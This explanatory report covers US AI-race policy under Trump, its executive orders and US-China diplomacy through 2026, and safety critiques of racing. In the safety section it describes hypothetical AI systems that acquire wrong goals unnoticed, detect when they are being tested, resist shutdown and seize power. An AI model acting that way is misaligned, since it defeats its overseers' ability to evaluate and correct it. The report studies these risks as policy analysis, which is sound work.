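# The Trump administration's policy of winning the AI race, and its critics

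## What the administration said and ordered in 2025

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a race for global dominance that the United States can and must win, above all against China. This position has shaped American policy on chips, power plants, state laws and diplomacy. Safety advocates question whether the winner would control the AI it had built, while foreign-policy analysts question whether China is running the same race and whether a lead in AI can last.

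A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running one takes computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialized chips in large data centers. Officials use "AI technology stack" to mean all the layers needed to run AI, from chips and data centers to models, applications and standards. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or other technology to named countries or buyers.

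The administration laid out the doctrine in 2025, mostly in one speech, one plan and six executive orders. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to cancel a predecessor's orders, assign work to agencies, and direct the use of powers and money that Congress has already granted, but not to appropriate new money or rewrite a statute. The January and July orders all state that agencies must act "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations."

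### The January order

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development of AI. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump later said this second order had revoked Biden's, but according to the notes to the US Code that Counsel Stack reproduces, the revocation was in Executive Order 14148, which he signed on his first day.

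In Order 14179, Trump told three of his advisers (for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security) to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever obstructed the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures. If they couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on AI in government, and by July it had issued new ones on how agencies use and buy AI.

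The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave the same three advisers 180 days to write a plan to achieve this. The order is little more than a page long and does not contain the words "China" or "race". It takes its definition of AI from a statute but does not define dominance.

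### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance first publicly laid out the policy in full on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that the summit series began as a way to get world leaders talking about AI safety after tools like ChatGPT arrived. Vance told the audience he had not come to talk about AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

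He said American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and the United States would be the partner of choice for countries adopting the technology. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and that American AI would never become a tool for censorship. Finally, he said the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", because AI would make people more productive and never replace them.

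The most widely quoted line came in a passage on energy, where Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won with reliable power plants and chip factories.

Vance also questioned the motives behind safety rules. He argued that the people who most aggressively demand regulation are very often those who already have an advantage in the market, so when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whom the regulations would benefit. As in other industries, compliance costs money, and a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a startup. Vance's example was the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, which he said left smaller firms to choose between endless legal costs and the risk of massive fines, so some blocked European users. Vance did not discuss whether the dangers behind safety rules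 are real, and his argument about who profits from a particular rule could be right even if they are.

He spoke of "hostile foreign adversaries" and of authoritarian regimes that had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and he promised to block such efforts. He warned the other governments in the room about cheap, subsidized technology, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", and said that partnering with such regimes "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He never named China, but it is hard to think of another country that fits his description of the equipment.

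Near the end of his speech, Vance softened his position on safety slightly. He had held the Marquis de Lafayette's sword the day before, and he compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands but useful for liberty in the right ones. Not all concerns about safety would "go out the window", he said, "but focus matters", and the focus now had to be opportunity. Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement, as Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. Such statements aren't binding, so the refusal had no legal effect, but it showed other governments that Washington would not join a common position it disliked.

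### The Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published the plan that Trump had commissioned in January, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), under the title "Winning the Race". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, signed it with David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. The 24-page plan contains over 90 federal actions, according to ABC News's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (Steakin, 2025).

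The plan presents AI as a race from its first sentence. The three officials' reason for wanting to win was that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and they expected the same country to grow richer and stronger militarily. A White House web page about the plan, *AI Action Plan*, lists security benefits instead of military ones. The officials also wrote that "just like we won the space race", the United States and its allies had to win this one.

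That is as close as the 2025 documents come to defining winning. The plan contains no measure of an ecosystem's size and no date by which the race ends. Unlike being first on the Moon, having the largest AI ecosystem is a position a country can lose the following year. The plan's opening paragraph is also unclear about whether the United States is already dominant. It describes the country as racing "to achieve" dominance, but three sentences later it describes the January order as being about how to "retain" it.

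The officials sorted their proposals under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

The innovation proposals are largely about removing rules. Agencies that distribute AI-related funding would consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to spend it, and would limit funding where those regulations might make it less effective. The Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years would be reviewed to make sure none unduly burdened AI innovation. The plan also favors open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The stated reason is partly strategic, since such models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, but developers would still choose whether to release them. Although the plan describes a race to build the best systems, the officials wrote that the bottleneck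 is slow adoption by large, established organizations, and not necessarily the availability of models or tools. They proposed test sites where companies could try AI under friendly regulators, and a "try-first" culture across industry.

On infrastructure, the officials worried about electricity. They wrote that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly built out its grid. Under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!", they recommended exempting many data-center projects from detailed environmental review, opening federal land to data centers and the power plants that feed them, and preventing existing power stations from closing early. They also wanted to keep hardware and software from foreign adversaries out of all of this infrastructure.

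Under its international pillar, the plan proposed exporting the full American AI technology stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" while denying advanced compute to adversaries. Failing to meet allies' demand, it said, would be "an unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals. The plan proposed exploring location checks on advanced chips, to confirm that none had ended up in a country of concern. It also proposed new export controls on the component sub-systems of chipmaking machines, many of which existing controls did not cover. If allies "backfill" by selling what American firms may not, the plan said, Washington should use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Both the exports and the controls follow from the plan's opening claim that the largest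 AI ecosystem will set the standards, since selling abroad would extend the American lead and withholding chips from rivals would protect it.

None of this had legal force when published. The officials described the contents as "policy recommendations", and many of the items name the agency that would have to act.

### The plan's safety provisions

Most of the plan is about deregulation and beating China, as ABC's headline suggested, but it also contains safety measures, some of them quite specific.

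The officials conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. They recommended a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control systems, and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail. They also proposed a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

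The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, particularly whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would also examine adversaries' models for backdoors and other malicious behavior, and Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

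The plan calls for federal agencies to add AI failures to the playbooks they already use for cyberattacks, and for standards and portable toolkits for response teams. On biology, it goes beyond voluntary measures by requiring every institution that receives federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen the ordered sequences and verify their customers. This requirement would be enforced. Suppliers would also get a way to share data about suspicious customers, so that a buyer turned away by one company could not simply go to another.

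The Institute for Law & AI said it was "particularly excited about" the sections on evaluation and on interpretability, and called the government's capacity to guard against such risks a matter for both parties. The praise for these sections seems deserved, but the officials justified the measures mostly in terms of the AI race. They want interpretability because unpredictable models are hard to use in defense, and they want to test American models because America leads, so the risks of those models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. The plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field). Nor does it treat loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system acting against their intentions, as a danger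 in its own right, though the introduction promises to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". None of the recommendations would require a company to submit a model for testing or to delay a release.

### Three orders on the same day

Trump signed three executive orders on July 23 that turned parts of the plan into instructions.

Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export program. Groups of companies would propose complete packages for a named country or region. Each package had to include hardware (chips, servers, storage and networking), data pipelines, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as healthcare or farming. The winning packages would get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. Congress had already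 created these tools, so Trump could use them for AI exports without a new law, but only within the money available. Proposals also had to comply with export controls, which the order did not relax.

The White House's Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), made AI data centers eligible for help if they need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The power lines, gas turbines and chip factories they depend on also qualify if they meet similar thresholds, such as a sponsor's commitment of at least $500 million. Environmental law requires a review for any "major Federal action", which can include a project that receives federal funding. Trump told agencies to presume that aid below half of a project's cost does not amount to substantial federal control. Under that presumption, a $200 million federal loan toward a $500 million data center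 would not trigger a review, though the project might still need one for some other federal permit. The order also immediately revoked a January 2025 Biden order on AI infrastructure, but easier rules under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts had to wait for the Environmental Protection Agency to write them.

The last of the three, Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), applies only to what the government buys. Trump wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models sold to everyone else work. Agencies may procure only language models that follow two principles: truth-seeking, meaning factual accuracy and openness about uncertainty, and ideological neutrality, meaning that developers do not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs. Trump's examples of the problem included an image generator that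 changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, which Vance had also complained about in Paris. A vendor can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing the instructions and specifications behind its model. A vendor that breaks its contract and fails to fix the problem pays the cost of removing the system. The government can set its own terms as a buyer, so the order required little from Congress, but agencies did not have to put the principles into new contracts until the budget office issued guidance, which was due within 120 days.

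### The Genesis Mission and the order against state laws

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which opens by placing America in "a race for global technology dominance". The order matches the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*.

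The Genesis Mission is meant to use AI to speed up science. COSSA's *Trump Administration launches AI-focused ‘Genesis Mission’* quotes the order's description of the government's scientific datasets as the world's largest collection. The Energy Department would use this data to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research work. Tech Policy Press listed six priority fields, including nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright would build a platform linking the national laboratories' supercomputers with other computing resources. The department set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Most of the 2025 documents are about removing obstacles for private companies, but here the government would build a platform itself. The president could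 order the department to pool its existing computers and data, but adding substantially to them would require money from Congress.

On December 11, Trump signed the year's last major AI order, Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which dealt with the states, several of which had passed AI laws. In July the administration had written in its plan that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" on AI, but the December order was more combative. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (ArentFox Schiff, *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework*), and he threatened to withhold certain federal funds from states with "onerous" laws.

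He also asked for a draft law under which Congress would replace differing state rules with a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the draft would leave some areas to the states, including child safety and the states' own purchases of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* adds that the national standard should itself protect children, respect copyright and prevent censorship.

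This order depended more on other branches of government than any other order of 2025. The lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues expected it to face legal hurdles and called its full impact uncertain. Trump could create the task force, order a review of state laws, and try to attach conditions to some federal grants, but he could not cancel a state law by executive order. A state law would stay in force until a court struck it down, Congress overrode it, or the state itself repealed it.

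## The administration's case for winning and how it shifted in 2026

In 2025, officials said far more about how to win the AI race than about what winning would mean. They used "winning" in at least three senses, which lead to different policies.

### Three meanings of winning

Sometimes winning means having the largest share of the world's AI use and setting the standards others follow. The Action Plan's opening claim about the largest AI ecosystem reflects this meaning, as does the program for exporting American chips, models and applications as a package. David Sacks was the most explicit, and in interviews in 2025 he used market share, which can be measured, as the test: the United States would have won if most of the world ran on American chips and models, and lost if it ran on Huawei's chips and Chinese models.

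In other statements, winning means a lasting military and economic lead. The officials opened the plan with a quotation from Trump on the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". When the plan came out, Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable", citing prosperity and national security. Winning in this sense depends on the gap between American and Chinese capabilities. The United States could stay ahead even if half the world used cheap Chinese models, and record chip sales would not guarantee that lead.

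Winning can also mean being the first to build a technology so powerful that the second-place country never recovers. Officials hint at this when they compare AI to the Moon landing or the Manhattan Project, each of which had a clear moment of success. JD Vance came close to saying it outright in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans might then be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

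The Action Plan names no finish line for the race and does not mention the usual candidates, AGI and superintelligence. In an August 2025 post on X, Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff, in which one model improves itself and leaves the rest behind, had been wrong because the leading models were clustering around similar scores. His evidence covered only one summer, but the post shows that a principal author of the policy did not base it on a race to superintelligence.

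The differences matter most for chips. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip one step below its best. An official who wants market share should welcome such sales, because they keep Chinese developers writing software for American hardware. An official who wants a lasting lead should worry that the same chips will train China's best models. One who expects a decisive technology soon should block the sales almost regardless of the consequences.

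In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own chips, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Low orders are bad news by the market-share test, but Bessent seemed untroubled and thought China was "probably many years behind". The same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. By late 2026, then, the administration was putting more weight on its lead than on its market share when it came to chips for China.

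### The argument for building faster

The case for the doctrine starts with power. When the plan came out, Sacks said AI could "alter the balance of power in the world". Because AI is useful in almost every field, a country with better models gets more out of its factories and laboratories, and the same models can help its armed forces plan operations and its spies find vulnerabilities in other countries' software. Nuclear weapons transformed the military balance but did little for any country's economy, whereas AI could change both. A government that believes this has strong reason to care which country leads.

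The next step in the argument is that early success leads to more success. Developers write software for the chips most people already use, customers choose the platform with the most software, and the revenue pays for the next generation of chips and models. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The administration is in a hurry because, if early customers tend to stay, a sale today is worth more than the same sale in five years. Officials also have in mind the governments that let Huawei into their 5G phone networks, later reversed the decision, and found the equipment slow and expensive to remove.

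The network effect is probably stronger for chips than for models. A company with years of code written for Nvidia's chips cannot easily move it to Huawei's, but it can often switch an application from one language model to another with little work. The network effect is therefore a better argument for exporting chips than for expecting this year's most popular model to keep its users.

The United States also starts ahead, with the leading chip designers, most of the best models and the most data-center capacity. Administration officials therefore saw the race as America's to lose, and they saw two main ways that could happen.

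One is regulation. In a speech in Texas in April 2025, Kratsios argued that America had chosen technological stagnation by weighing down the people who build things. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applied the same reasoning to state AI laws. He told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year, and that a patchwork of state rules would hold American developers back just as competition with China was intensifying. He wanted Congress to impose a moratorium on such laws, a "learning period" in which lawmakers could find out what problems AI actually caused. In this argument, as in Vance's about incumbents, the patchwork would hurt small companies most.

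The other is a shortage of electricity. The officials compare America's stagnant grid with China's growing one. This is perhaps the least controversial part of their case, since advanced chips need power to run, and even someone who rejects the whole idea of a race could want the grid to grow.

The officials conclude that building faster is safer. If the United States slowed down alone, they argue, China would build powerful AI instead. The leading country can also write the technical standards, and it meets new dangers first, which is how the officials justified testing American frontier models. Someone who was very worried about AI, but even more worried about the Chinese government having the best AI, could reasonably accept this argument.

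The administration's case leans heavily on two premises. The first is that China would keep racing whatever the United States did. If it wouldn't, both countries could slow down together. The second is that the main danger lies in who owns the most powerful AI, rather than in whether its owner can control it. Trump had to defend both premises in public in the fall of 2026.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

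On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down to give safety measures time to catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. Reporters asked Trump about it the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne.

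The line is nearly a tautology, and it fits all three meanings of winning, which may be part of its appeal. Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers "that won't happen". He also said, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but didn't name any guardrails. On the flight home he denied that he was downplaying the risks and said AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot".

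He also argued that winning would itself help with the risks. He did not explain how in his quoted remarks, but Bessent gave one version of the argument in November, when he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is plausible, because a defender with better AI can find and fix flaws before an attacker with worse AI exploits them. But the argument covers only the risks from other people's AI. If an American company lost control of its own system, a lead over China would not help, and might mean that the accident happened in America first.

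Republican leaders in Congress largely agreed with Trump. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted Congress to act so that AI development could slow down. AsiaOne noted that neither offered concrete steps.

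### The September summit and the dialogue

Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington later that month. On September 24, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) relayed the post from Bloomberg.

Xi did not seem to agree. At the White House he spoke of a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as some openness to setting boundaries. His words were general and committed China to nothing, and China has its own reasons to prefer talk of shared safety to the American export controls it complains about. Even so, the premise that China would never slow down looked a little less certain once Xi was publicly asking for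 limits and Trump was declining them.

Late on September 25, the White House announced that the U.S. and Chinese governments would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. They would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported for Axios that some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

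The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one describes the same arrangements as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The two accounts differ even on what to call the technology, so the governments had probably agreed on little else.

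The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts might make relations more durable than personal diplomacy between the leaders could.

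The dialogue has already met if the September trade talks count as a meeting. China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This would explain why both governments called the November session the "next exchange".

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The November talks were still pending a week later, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds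 Remain Unclear* (2026). As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or published any result from it.

### The accord, the new name and the task force

At home, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House around the end of September and said they had signed a voluntary accord, which he calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it, the industry would in effect police itself, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

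Voluntary promises give employees, customers and journalists something to hold a company to, and the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that misleads the public about its practices. But a company can also walk away from a voluntary accord. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, three months before he signed the order that Trump later revoked, so the accord returned Trump's policy to roughly where Biden's had started.

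Trump also signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", directing the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law permits. The new term has the same legal definition as the old one for now, but he gave his science adviser 60 days to propose an updated definition to Congress, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

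The new name makes the policy easy to misread. Researchers use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, but in an American government document the term may now refer to ordinary software, such as a program that sorts mail. An official who promises to lead the world in super intelligence is not necessarily trying to build a machine that outthinks humanity, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not necessarily about such machines. The change makes it harder to tell when officials do mean a decisive technology.

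On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump wrote that the Force would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It would also consult consumers, religious organizations, companies and others.

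Staying ahead comes first in that description. The four members cover intelligence, defense, consumer protection and hiring, but none comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests frontier models. As a coordinating group, the Force can still ask CAISI for help, and warnings about dangerous models may reach the president quickly because the intelligence chief leads it. As announced, though, neither the Force nor the accord requires companies to submit models for testing before release.

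### Guardrails without "robust regulation"

By November Trump was speaking more favorably of guardrails. Early in the month he said he didn't mind them as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he met Xi for an hour in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards he told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

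The same day, Trump told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if "guardrails" means measures that companies and governments agree to, and "regulation" means rules that a court can enforce. That reading also fits the accord with the AI companies.

Bessent described a more definite result, telling CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same answer he gave a much narrower version, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". That might cover only the decision to launch an attack, whereas the first version would also cover a drone choosing a target. Either version would extend Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people should keep control over the use of nuclear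 weapons.

The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but the report mentions no agreement on military decisions. Until the governments publish a text, Bessent's description is weak evidence of what either side would feel bound to do.

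Most of this amounts to a change of tone. Trump still describes AI as a race with China. He accepts a guardrail only while it leaves America comfortably placed against China, so he will drop it whenever it would lose the country much ground. The friendlier diplomacy did not soften the competition either. The new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. At that meeting, Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

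The administration's account of the danger has changed more. The 2025 plan treated China as a source of threats and its models as products to inspect for backdoors. By November 2026, Bessent was talking about risks the two countries shared and a channel for warning each other. Such a channel is useful only if an accident in one country can hurt the other, and winning the race would not prevent such an accident.

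Bessent answered that keeping people in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". That may be true of a decision to go to war, which neither government would want to leave to a machine. The claim is much harder to make about testing models before release, which he had also raised, because a company that waits for test results loses time to one that doesn't. If the dialogue ever produced a rule requiring such tests, the administration would have to decide whether to give up some speed.

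## How safety advocates judge the race

Safety advocates mainly object that the first country to build superintelligence wins nothing if it can't control the system. They add that racing makes losing control more likely, because it is easy to abandon caution when a rival is close behind.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, says a study by its president, Anthony Aguirre, explains why superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". American officials usually talk about AI as something a country has, like a fleet or a power station, but a superintelligent system might have aims of its own.

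Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how an AI system could end up with the wrong goals without its developers noticing. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behavior they like, but many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training. The difference may appear only once the system is in use. Tests may not reveal it either, since the most advanced models can often detect when someone is testing them. Even without being hostile, a system with the wrong goals could do harm by using up resources that people need. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could hardly achieve its goals afterwards.

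The alignment problem is the task of making AI systems act as their developers intend, and nobody knows how hard it will be to solve for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Their argument doesn't depend on certainty, because winning would not be worth even a modest chance of extinction.

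### A model of cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model to express the claim that racing makes things worse. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

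Even the more capable team can be left with no good option. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.6, and its rival has 0.4 and spends nothing on safety, so the rival scores 0.4. The leader wins only if its capability minus its safety level is greater than 0.4. Its safety level therefore has to stay below 0.2, which puts the risk of disaster above 80%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, it would score only 0.1, and the rival would win with an AI that was certain to cause a disaster.

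Whether a rival would behave so recklessly depends on how much it minds losing, which the model represents as enmity, e. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, so the team loses nothing by taking any risk.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety settles at its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just below s minus the lead, and that would be its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is higher than the lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80% if the enmity is 1, as in the example, and 60% if it is 0.5.

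Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average risk of 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, and about 67% if both teams know both. The risk rises because teams that know they are close take fewer safety precautions. The Action Plan recommends gathering intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which in this model would be reassuring if it revealed a large American lead and harmful if it revealed a small one.

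These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a real company's safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that a team without precautions always causes a disaster. The model is more useful for showing that teams can end up taking terrible risks even when all of them understand the danger.

### What a lead could buy

The same formula supports the administration's policy. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 would cut the risk from 80% to 50%, and a lead of 1 would eliminate it, so faster American progress and tighter export controls could both make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in June 2024. He wrote that if the United States had a "healthy lead", it could "cash in" part of that lead to get safety right, for example by putting extra work into alignment at the critical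 moment.

In the model, the leader uses its whole lead to work on safety, but a real country might choose not to. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to dominate AI while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also worry that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Their first objection seems hard to answer from the 2025 documents, which would fund safety research but never require a company to delay a release.

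Halving the enmity between rivals makes the leader as safe as doubling its lead would, and it doesn't require beating anyone. JD Vance's warning that Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI gave them a reason to build faster, but also a reason to accept more risk.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. For the sake of argument, they accept most of what supporters of a race believe: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first will have enough power to dominate everyone else (a "decisive strategic advantage"), national security depends on who controls it first, and a rival is racing or soon will be.

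Under those assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change two of the payoffs, whose ranking matters more than their exact size.

| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff on the racing view | Payoff after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
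| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 1 |

Safety advocates assign a lower value to an outcome in which rival countries all race, because they see five possible catastrophes. A misaligned AGI could take over, or the people controlling an aligned one could misuse it. A country that feared losing could start a preventive war. Many smaller disruptions could add up until society broke down. People could also gradually hand power to AI systems that each did as they were told. Better alignment would directly prevent only the takeover. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

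Supporters of racing reply that safety research also needs AI progress, since researchers learn most from advanced models and may soon use them to do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests used to decide when a developer should stop, and these are of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop.

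Safety advocates see less benefit in racing alone because dominance may require a long lead, which is difficult to keep when competitors can steal or copy models. If AI systems began improving themselves very quickly, one country might pull far ahead, but its government would also be more likely to lose control of the result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because under the new payoffs a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case therefore depends on one country's choice influencing the other's. They think American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely, in which case the choice is between a payoff near 3 for holding back and one near 1 for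 racing. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless.

They also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, the payoff when both sides race could fall below 0, and holding back might be better even if the rival races. But a rival racing alone could also lose control, so the payoff for holding back might have to fall too.

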